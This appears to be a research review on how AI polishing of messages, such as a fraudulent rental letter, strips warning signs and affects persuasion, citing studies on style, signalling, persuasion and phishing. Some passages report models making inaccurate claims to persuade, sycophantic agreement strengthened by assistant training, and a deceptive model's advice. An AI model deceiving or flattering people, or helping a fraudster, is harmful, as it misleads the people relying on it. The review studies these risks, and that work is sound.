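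Assistant training clearly gives a model's writing a recognisable style. But a detector can recognise a style that isn't warm, and detectors may be better at spotting assistants' writing just because most AI-generated text comes from assistants.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two small models through successive stages of training. The models' short stories became more predictable after training on example replies, and still more predictable after training on preferences. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models' writing with human writing and found that a base version of Llama 3.1 performed best overall. On some texts, an assistant-trained model's results clustered tightly together, much as the models' emails did in the HR game.

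The closest evidence on tone concerns offensive language. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B tended to answer offensive prompts in the same tone. The assistant-trained versions did this much less, but still did it sometimes. If the same holds for milder rudeness, a base model given the landlord's curt draft would continue curtly, while an assistant would soften it. It may not hold, because developers specifically train assistants not to be offensive and have less reason to train them out of being brisk.

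Other results suggest that some of the positivity comes from before assistant training. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could identify weak research proposals. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B caught 19.0% of them and the assistant-trained version caught 19.2%, so both were about equally over-optimistic. When prompted to judge more harshly, the base model overcorrected more, catching 98.7% of the weak proposals but recognising only 3.4% of the good ones, compared with 89.3% and 17.2% for the assistant. Assistant training seems to have made this model less responsive to the tone of its instructions but no more positive by default.

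Training can also strengthen a tendency that already exists. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined the parts of a model that carry a user's stated opinion into its answer. The base model already had these parts, but the strongest of them had more than twice as much effect after assistant training, as we would expect from the formula for preference training.

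The distinction between base models and assistant models has also become less clear. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* reports that davinci-002, an old OpenAI model, was the last base model in its comparison whose training data did not include text generated by earlier language models. A recent base model may therefore have learned an assistant's manners from other assistants' output before its own assistant training began. If so, comparing the base and assistant versions of a recent model would underestimate the influence of assistant training across the industry, and a developer who changed only the last stage of training might not remove those manners.

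Assistant training very probably contributes to the polished, uniform style, but the evidence that it causes the warmth in letters is indirect. A better test would have a model write the same rent reminder with and without assistant training and compare the results for warmth and politeness, but none of these studies did that.

### Unkind characters

If training had made models unable to write unkindly, they should struggle to do so even in fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models of the time play 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Other models scored the portrayals, deducting points for inconsistencies with each character's personality. Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62.

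The models had trouble playing villains, but not because they made them nice. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult and threaten each other, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and calculated smiles. Claude wrote hostility easily but had more trouble with a character who hides bad intentions behind good manners.

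Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not test any base models. Safety training also doesn't easily explain why paragons described as loyal lost an average of 3.43 points, about the same as the 3.39 lost by villains described as manipulative. Loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training, so some characters may simply be harder to play. The raters were models too, and might share the weaknesses they were supposed to detect.

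Even if models do play manipulators badly, this would do little to protect the person hunting for a flat. The fraudster can instead ask for a letter from an honest, considerate landlord, who is much closer to the characters that models play best.

### Default or limit?

There is only weak evidence that models can't drop their warmth when writing as someone else. Qwen 3 30B couldn't write cold emails when told to, but it improved after seeing a few, and Claude wrote insults for characters who should have been more subtle. Models also differ considerably on villains, where GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 and Qwen3-Max scored 2.33, so any difficulty probably depends at least partly on how developers train them. Models do struggle to capture an individual's style, but a letter can be cold without sounding like its sender.

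By default, the model's warmth and courtesy seem to carry over strongly into emails, with more mixed results elsewhere. A user who wants a colder letter can probably get one by asking clearly or supplying an example. A user with no particular tone in mind, whether an honest landlord or a fraudster, will often send something kinder than what they wrote.

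## What can a reader no longer tell once a message has been polished?

Someone who gets a considerate letter from a landlord might guess that the landlord took some trouble over it, writes well and thought about how it would feel to read. Those guesses were reasonable until recently, because a letter like that took effort or skill. If an AI assistant made the letter considerate, the reader will probably make the same guesses with much less reason to.

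### Why courtesy was evidence

The economist Michael Spence's work on signalling in the 1970s explained why a degree can impress employers even if its subject is useless to them. An action is good evidence about someone only if other kinds of people wouldn't find it worth faking, either because it is harder for them or because they gain less from it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) applies this idea to writing.

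Suppose a careful letter takes time worth £5. For a landlord with one flat, a letter that attracts a good tenant might be worth £30. For a fraudster who writes to hundreds of people, most of whom never reply, each careful letter might bring in £2 on average. The landlord writes carefully and the fraudster doesn't, because

£30 > £5 > £2

If an assistant cuts the cost of a careful letter from £5 to a penny, both senders will write one, and the reader can no longer use it to tell them apart. Halving the cost would not have done this, because £2.50 is still more than the £2 that one of them expects to gain. But courtesy never did much to rule out a fraudster who expected to take £1,000 from one promising victim, because that fraudster would have spent the £5 anyway.

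Some messages also show what the writer knows. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that a good apology has to describe what happened and whom it hurt, which is hard to do without thinking about it. A model can now supply much of this kind of detail too, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it congratulated the new father in the human-resources game.

The best evidence that easier writing weakens such signals comes from Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs where applicants send a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) scored how closely proposals for coding jobs addressed the job posting. Before language models became common, raising this score by one standard deviation helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted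 successful work. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer fell by 52% after the site launched that tool in April 2023. The release of GPT-4 a month earlier may explain part of the drop. The correlation fell even for letters that applicants wrote without the tool, so people who still made the effort got less credit for it. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, which are harder to fake.

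Tailoring isn't the same as courtesy. These employers were also well placed to adapt, and those who had recently hired for similar work reacted most strongly. Someone who looks for a flat every few years gets little practice and may have no record of the landlord's past behaviour.

### How much survives polishing

The hiring studies show how readers responded to cheap writing. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured how much information about the sender is left in the text. They treat polishing as a channel, rather like a telephone line. A sender in some state *s*, such as being more or less hostile, writes a message. A model polishes it, and a reader estimates *s* from the result. The share of the signal that gets through is its retention:

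retention = (correlation of *s* with estimates from polished messages) / (correlation of *s* with estimates from original messages)

For most signals, the correlation compares rankings. It is 1 if the reader puts all the senders in the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than chance. Nobody knows how the senders felt, so *s* is the rating human annotators gave the original message.

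Chen and Chen used four fairly small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, to polish about 34,000 English texts, mostly tweets, online comments and requests. They measured six social signals: toxicity (hostile or abusive language), politeness, emotional intensity, irony, empathy and distress. They did this mainly with classifiers, programs trained to estimate each signal from human writing. For comparison, they also translated the messages into German and back, which rewords a text without trying to improve it.

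| Rewriter and request | Words changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B, polish | 13% | 90% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, polish | 25% | 76% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, make more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% |

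Across all the conditions, changing another 10% of the words reduced the toxicity signal by about 10 percentage points and the politeness signal by 8. The signals for irony, empathy and topic each fell by less than one point.

The translation results suggest that polishing removes hostility in particular. Translation changed nearly as many words as Qwen2.5-7B did but kept far more of the toxicity signal. But translation lost about as much of the politeness signal as Qwen2.5-7B did, so some of that loss may come from rewording of any kind.

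Most of the drop in toxicity came from the most hostile messages. After Llama polished them, the classifier rated the most hostile fifth 1.88 standard deviations less toxic, compared with 0.16 for the least hostile fifth. In one case, Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it, and removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that had it. A good editor would remove both, but they are much of how a reader can tell that someone is angry.

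When asked to correct only grammar, Llama made few other changes and Qwen3-14B made fewer still, so a fraudster who asks either model just to correct the spelling would get little extra courtesy. Abdulhai and colleagues found much heavier rewriting when they asked other models for only the necessary corrections, so the amount of added courtesy probably depends on the model and the wording of the request.

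### Shift or collapse?

If polishing made every letter seem two points politer on a ten-point scale, a reader who knew this could subtract two. Chen and Chen call such a change a shift. They call it a collapse when polishing turns a curt draft and a kind one into the same letter, so that nobody can tell from the letter which draft it came from.

To separate the two, they retrained the classifier on polished messages, so that it could learn what hostility looks like after polishing. Its correlation with the toxicity ratings had been 0.830 on the original messages and 0.345 on Llama's versions. Retraining raised it to 0.533, which recovered

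(0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345) = 39%

of the loss. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. The researchers also used Qwen3-14B as a reader and told it that an AI had polished the message, but this recovered only 6% of its toxicity loss. Knowing that a message has been through an assistant seems to help much less than practice with many such messages.

The other 61% may still be recoverable. The retrained classifier was the same size as before and learned from at most 4,000 messages, so a better reader might recover more. The loss is certain to be permanent only where different drafts have become the same text.

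Chen and Chen also simulated a reader picking out the most hostile tenth of a group in which half the senders use Llama to polish their messages. The original classifier found 73% of the hostile senders who hadn't polished and 6% of those who had. Choosing a tenth of the group at random would find 10%, so polishing made these senders look safer than average. A reader used to polished text should do better than this classifier, which had not been retrained.

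### What this means for fraud

Chen and Chen measured how hostile or polite a message seemed, not whether its sender was honest. A fraudster's draft may already be polite, and a charming lie would count as polite both before and after polishing, so the 73% and 6% figures are not rates of catching fraudsters. The study also used programs as readers, which makes its results more relevant to automated moderation than to a person reading one letter about a flat.

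Whether polishing hides anything about fraud depends on whether honest and dishonest people would otherwise write differently. Suppose one listing in ten is fake, and that 60% of fraudsters but only 20% of honest landlords write carelessly. (These numbers are invented.) Bayes' rule gives the odds of fraud after reading the letter:

odds after = odds before × (probability of such a letter from a fraudster / probability from an honest landlord)

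For a careless letter, the odds of fraud are 1/9 × 0.6/0.2 = 1/3, or a 25% chance. For a careful letter, they are 1/9 × 0.4/0.8 = 1/18, or about a 5% chance. If everybody polishes their letters, every letter is careful and the chance of fraud is 10% again. A reader who trusts careful letters as much as before will put it at about 5%, roughly half the true risk.

If fraudsters and honest landlords were equally likely to write carelessly, polishing would hide nothing about fraud. The fake landlord's draft was as curt as the real one's, so curtness was no clue in that pair. We can therefore infer that polishing can remove warning signs from the letters of fraudsters who would otherwise have left some, but not that it hides dishonesty in general or that most fraudsters need the help.

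### What people notice

People react differently to AI-assisted messages when they suspect the help. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue in a chat app. Some could use Google's "smart replies", short suggested responses that tend to be cheerful. When someone's partner used more of them, that person rated the partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who thought their partner was using smart replies gave lower ratings. Their suspicions correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Random assignment supports the benefit of actual use, but the penalty for suspected use is only a correlation, so people may have suspected partners they already disliked.

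In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs about political issues, then had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write versions for them. The writers could edit the AI versions but did so only 23% of the time. Other people, who weren't told about any AI, rated the writers of both versions. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry. They also seemed better educated, much more likely to be native English speakers and, on most measures, more alike. The writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained the most in apparent confidence.

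Röttger and colleagues then tested trust with real money. Each of 802 readers had 20p and could give some to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive three times that amount and choose how much to return. On average, readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unassisted ones. They gave 2.49p more where the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and 0.58p more where it had changed them little. Both kinds of paragraph came from the same pool of people, so the extra trust probably doesn't reflect better character. Warmth can't explain all of it either, since the assisted paragraphs also seemed clearer and far more informative.

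Polishing does not always increase trust. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people a mix of original and AI-edited posts. People identified the edited posts with 49% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and on average trusted them no more or less than the originals. The study used only six original posts, all written for a professional network, so there may have been little to improve, whereas a fraudster with poor English would have more to gain from polishing.

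### Unknown, suspected or disclosed

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what people assume when nobody mentions AI. They showed 647 Americans messages such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application from a nanny. ChatGPT had drafted all of them, but the researchers varied what they told people about the author:

| What people were told | Average impression of the sender |
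|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| The sender wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI generated it | −0.94 |

The scores combine ten traits, including friendliness and trustworthiness, and 0 is roughly the average across the experiment. People who were told nothing judged the sender as favourably as those who were told the sender had written every word.

Even an explicit warning had only a modest effect. The ratings of people who were unsure imply that they saw about a 19% chance that AI had generated the message, assuming they averaged the two possibilities by how likely they thought each was. Yet 46% of them had used AI to write or edit messages to others in the previous two weeks. Another explanation, according to Zhu and Molnar, is that people may prefer to give a sender the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation would be worse.

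The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including a dating profile, and found the same pattern. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who were told nothing about who wrote a message assumed as much mental effort had gone into it as those who believed a person had written it. Molnar reports in The Conversation that people who often used AI were no more suspicious. But the situations were imagined and nothing was at stake, so someone about to send a deposit to a stranger might be more careful.

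Disclosing AI help seems to make a message weaker evidence about its sender, but it doesn't always count against the sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send a particular apology. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the apology doesn't help a reader tell which kind of person sent it. The apology scored 0.75 without a label and exactly 0.50 with a label saying that AI had helped. Disclosure made senders seem less warm when they apologized or gave thanks, but not when they boasted or blamed someone.

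Studies disagree about how far this penalty extends. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which using AI only to correct an apology's spelling or grammar did no harm, while Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty for AI-assisted messages as well as fully AI-written ones. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that disclosure increased trust when the text was a research abstract, perhaps because readers care less about the author's feelings there. The person hunting for a flat sees no label, so they are most like the people in Zhu and Molnar's experiment who were told nothing.

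## Does a warm or polite tone make people easier to persuade?

In Röttger and colleagues' trust game, the AI-assisted writers seemed friendlier, but they also differed in other ways. To measure the effect of friendliness alone, researchers have to change a message's tone without changing its content. A few have come close to this, mostly with political arguments, and found that warmth had a smaller effect than some well-known theories of persuasion suggest.

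### Why tone might matter

The social psychologist Robert Cialdini counts liking and reciprocity among the main reasons people agree to requests. We agree more readily with people we like, and we feel obliged to return favours, even small ones we never asked for. The landlord's letter draws on both, and the tenant may feel that its consideration deserves prompt payment in return. If Cialdini is right, warmth should increase compliance even when it adds nothing to the argument.

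Susan Fiske and colleagues argue that we judge other people mainly on warmth and on competence, which is whether they can act on their intentions. So warmth should persuade most when the reader's main worry is the sender's motives, as it is for someone about to pay a stranger. It could make a message less persuasive when the reader mainly wants expertise. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that when people wanted to be accurate, cold but competent sources persuaded them more than warm but incompetent ones.

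The effect of tone should also depend on how closely people read. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, people can be persuaded by weighing the arguments or by surface cues, such as whether the writer seems nice. They weigh the arguments when they have the time and a reason to, and attitudes that change this way last longer. Tone should therefore affect a skimmed email more than a carefully read contract. The prediction for fraud is unclear, because a request for £1,000 gives people a reason to read closely, but a deadline pushes them to hurry.

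Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory starts from the request itself. Asking someone for something intrudes on their freedom and may suggest that the asker thinks little of them, so speakers soften requests in proportion to their weight:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition the request is in their culture. Suppose we score each from 1 to 5 and add the scores. A landlord asks a prospective tenant they have never met for a £1,000 deposit. The distance is 5, the tenant's power is perhaps 2 (they can walk away, but flats are scarce) and the imposition is 5, so the weight is 12. Asking the same person to confirm a viewing time scores 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. "Does 3pm still suit you?" is polite enough for the viewing, but most people requesting the deposit would apologise for asking so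 early and give a reason.

The formula predicts how polite a request will be, not whether anyone will grant it. But readers may notice when the politeness doesn't fit the request. Too little seems rude, and too much can seem insincere or suggest that the request is bigger than it looks. Politeness can also undercut urgency. Brown and Levinson observed that speakers drop it in emergencies, so a message warning that an account will close within the hour is probably less believable if it asks the reader to respond whenever convenient.

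### Changing the tone and keeping the argument

In the cleanest test of warmth, Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK whether a fictional city should approve a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants read experts' recommendation to approve it, then chatted with an AI assistant that argued the experts were exaggerating. Every version used the same prewritten arguments, but the warm versions also praised people's questions and added emojis. Some versions, both warm and neutral, explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies.

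The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor analogies, lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or analogies reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. These differences in style didn't detectably change what people decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

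Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The backfire was smaller than the effects the study could reliably detect, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers, which had changed along with the tone. Participants rated the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly assistant with a gushing one, and it doesn't show how a curt letter compares with a kind one.

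Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, tested a much wider gap in tone. They asked 3,303 people in Britain and the United States to write down a political position, and a language model replied with a respectful or disrespectful counterargument. A respectful tone raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, compared with six points for using evidence instead of emotion. It also made people more open to other views on the issue, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed anyone's position.

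In a 2022 experiment described in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) paired up 1,574 people who disagreed about gun regulation in the United States. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested gentler versions of one person's messages. People accepted about two-thirds of these suggestions, so the polite text came from a real person with a model's help, much as the landlord's letter does. The rewrites kept to the same topics but contained more positive emotion, hedging and acknowledgement. Their partners had a better opinion of the conversation and became more willing to respect their opponents' right to argue their case. Their partners' views on gun policy stayed the same. The researchers had expected this, since they designed the tool to help people feel understood rather than to win arguments.

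*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) also found that tone made little difference. A model argued against conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs held by 955 people, and it was about as effective with a human-like conversational tone as without one.

### Facts without rapport, and rapport without facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closest to separating warmth from content. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then tried to talk them out of it, with different instructions for each group. Another model scored the opening message of each conversation for its use of facts and for rapport, which meant validating the person, finding common ground and attending to their feelings.

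| Instruction to the model | Facts and evidence, compared with the standard version | Rapport, compared with the standard version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | – | – | 10.9 points |
| Inform, don't persuade | −0.17 | −1.42 | 11.6 points |
| Keep replies short | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without facts or reasoning | −1.90 | −0.03 | 3.8 points |

The two middle columns are in standard deviations. The model was at least as persuasive after it dropped much of its rapport. It lost about two-thirds of its persuasive effect when it kept the rapport but dropped the facts, even though it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead.

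The experiment could detect only large differences. For the version told to inform, the results are compatible with a loss of up to 3.7 points, so rapport might still account for up to a third of the standard version's effect. The instructions also changed more than rapport. Still, if warmth were the main cause, the last two rows of the table should look very different. Rand had already concluded this from an earlier follow-up, telling Nieman Lab that "the politeness isn't key".

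In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, one tailored message was about 79% as persuasive as a whole conversation. A letter can therefore persuade people without a back-and-forth to build rapport.

### Facts, personalisation and rapport on a larger scale

The largest study of persuasion by AI models had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

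Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The models shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Another instruction was based on deep canvassing, a technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and listens before making any argument. This was the closest the study came to testing rapport, and it did significantly worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's own moral values also did significantly worse than the basic instruction.

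Personalisation made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and trained others on data that also covered age, education and party. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily researchers can overrate personalisation. According to Yazan and colleagues, an analysis of three of the paper's experiments identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but when a further experiment included a group that received no personalised answers, the difference was not significant. Researchers could overrate warmth in the same way, because models are warm in nearly all their conversations, successful or not.

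The number of checkable claims a model made did predict how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change, and predicted differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the study's conditions. The claims did not have to be true. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% otherwise. Even if persuasion depends mostly on content, a model can still help a fraudster write a convincing letter, because it can supply plausible details as easily as courtesy.

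Assistant training also made a difference. That March 2025 version shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than an August 2024 version of the same model, a bigger gain than the study's estimate for using a hundred times as much computing power in training. The newer version also made more inaccurate claims. The two versions may have differed in warmth too, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from tone. But it shows that a developer can make a model noticeably more persuasive without making it larger.

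### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, compared AI with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9.

The AI's speed and the length of its replies seem to explain most of this. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer outperformed debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

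People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, but rapport fell too. People felt less understood (by 7 points) and enjoyed the conversation less (by 6). Claims are probably a better explanation than rapport, because they also predict which people persuade best. Human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on information.

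*When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared models with people who were paid to persuade, and reports no significant effect of a message's emotional content.

### Getting people to act

Almost all these results concern opinions. When researchers also measured actions, facts no longer had an advantage. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

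The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These are few data points, so a moderate correlation could have escaped notice. But the strategy of giving people information about the issue, which was among the best at changing opinions, was the worst at getting signatures:

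| Strategy | Increase in signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any mixture the model chose | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan how they would act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

All eight strategies worked, and the gap between the best and worst was fairly small. None of them isolated warmth, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warmer request would have gained more signatures. But its results do mean we can't conclude that tone has no effect on action just because the opinion studies found that facts matter more for opinions.

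Information can still help to increase donations. In the 2026 comparison with professionals, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a fundraising firm each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers. People also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, people who felt convinced may have rated everything higher, so the ratings can't show that empathy increased donations.

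### Does tone persuade, or keep people reading?

These experiments would miss one way in which tone could matter a great deal. They paid people to take part, so nearly everyone read what the model wrote. Outside an experiment, people delete messages that annoy them. The chance that someone complies is

P(complies) = P(keeps reading) × P(complies, having kept reading)

Suppose that 20% of recipients read a curt message to the end and 5% of those do what it asks, so that 1% of recipients comply. If a kinder version persuades readers no better but gets 30% of recipients to finish it, 1.5% comply. That is half as many victims again, from a change that would have shown no effect at all on people whom researchers had paid to read. (These numbers are invented.)

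Some evidence fits this idea. A respectful tone drew better replies and made people more open to other views, but didn't change their positions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to using AI to change behaviour is getting people to engage at all.

Other evidence counts against the idea that politeness keeps people talking. Fewer than half of the participants in the gun-regulation study were in chats that ran to their full length, so many people did leave early. If politeness had kept them talking, chats with gentler messages should have lasted longer, but Argyle and colleagues report several checks supporting their assumption that the rewrites did not affect how long people stayed. However, these participants had signed up to talk about politics, unlike someone who opens an unexpected email.

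Once people are reading a message, its content accounts for most of any change in their opinions, and its tone has at most a modest effect. Whether tone gets more people to start reading is still mostly a guess.

### From political opinions to a deposit

A political argument can be good whoever makes it, so people can consider a claim that a policy would cut hospital waiting times without caring whether the speaker is kind. The person hunting for a flat has to judge the sender too, because even an accurate listing is no use from a dishonest sender. On Fiske's account, people judge a stranger's intentions by their warmth, so warmth should matter more here than in a political argument. Röttger and colleagues' trust game is closer to the flat hunter's situation than any of the opinion studies, though its readers had very little to lose.

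The person hunting for a flat also wants what the message offers. In the petition experiments, the models changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but they gained signatures mainly among people who did. A request for a deposit is more like asking a supporter to sign, because the reader only needs convincing that it's safe to go ahead. A courteous letter may help simply by giving them no reason to stop.

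Participants in these studies usually knew they were dealing with an AI, and the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). If praise from an assistant puts people on their guard, as Yazan and colleagues suspect, the same praise might work better in a letter that seems to come from a landlord. People may also learn to resist with practice. In the study of paid persuaders, participants followed a deceptive model's advice less often as the questions went on. A flat hunter may deal with only one fake landlord and so never get that practice.

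Larger stakes could weaken the effect of tone. People lose almost nothing by signing a petition, and the donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus. Someone about to send £1,000 has good reason to check the address, ask for a viewing or talk to a friend, and a pleasant letter can't stop those checks from exposing a fake listing.

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This seriously limits the AI's usefulness to a political campaign, but it doesn't matter to a fraudster, who needs to be believed only until the victim pays the deposit.

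## What do phishing studies show about tone?

Security researchers and employers regularly send people fake phishing emails and record what happens. These tests are closer to the flat hunter's situation than the persuasion experiments are, because the sender lies about who they are and the recipient often doesn't know it's a test. They provide fairly good evidence that a message works better when its story fits the reader, but very little evidence about the effects of warmth and politeness.

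### What a click measures

Much of the data comes from simulated campaigns, in which an employer sends its staff imitation phishing emails and software records who opens them, clicks the link, enters a password or reports the message. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 of these emails, which a large research university sent to 19,341 employees in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020.

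| What the employee did | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Opened the email (only some campaigns tracked this) | 35.15% |
| Clicked the link | 12.47% |
| Reported the email | 5.62% |
| Entered login details (only some campaigns asked for them) | 2.99% |

Some rows cover fewer campaigns than others, so we can't divide one by another to find what share of clickers gave away a password. The low login rate still suggests that many people stop after clicking.

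People sometimes click a link in a phishing email out of curiosity or habit, so a click doesn't show that they believed the story. Counting clicks also misses frauds that don't need one, such as a rental scam in which a fake landlord wants a reply and then a bank transfer.

Researchers sometimes instead recruit volunteers who agree to receive emails for a study but aren't told that some will be deceptive. The researchers can then ask the volunteers why they clicked, but volunteers may read their email more warily than usual.

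In a sorting task, people say which emails are phishing, or what they would do with each. These tasks are cheap and safe, but researchers tell people to look for deception, which a fraudster would never do. People also overrate their performance. In a 2016 experiment by Wang, Li and Rao, summarised by Hydari and colleagues, 600 people judged 16 emails each, and 80% were more confident than their accuracy justified.

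In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 papers on machine-written phishing and found that they mainly assess whether a model's text looks like plausible phishing. Fewer measure whether anyone clicks, gives away information or pays.

### Who clicks, and on what

University employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking itself, which also brought up a training page, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The higher estimate ranged from 4.1 points when two successive emails shared no appeals to 11.1 points when they used exactly the same ones. People may therefore be vulnerable to particular appeals, and a friendly email could work well on a few people while barely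 changing the average click rate.

Researchers have had less success describing the people who click. In 2021, Tornblad and colleagues reviewed 32 characteristics that studies had linked to falling for phishing and found inconsistent results for many of them. For example, web experience protected students in one study, but heavier internet use made them more vulnerable in another.

In an older study, Vishwanath and colleagues surveyed students whose university had recently received a real phishing email. Those who paid attention to the email's source and grammar said they were less likely to respond. A model could therefore help a fraudster by correcting an email's grammar, even if it added no warmth.

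The other study tested whether trusting people are easier to deceive, as we might expect if warmth works by making readers trust the sender. Wright and Marett sent 299 students an email from an invented database administrator, and 32% replied with a code they were supposed to keep secret. Students with a trusting disposition were no more likely to reply with the code, although those with a more suspicious view of humanity were less likely. This is weak evidence for or against the idea that warmth works through trust, because the email wasn't written to be warm.

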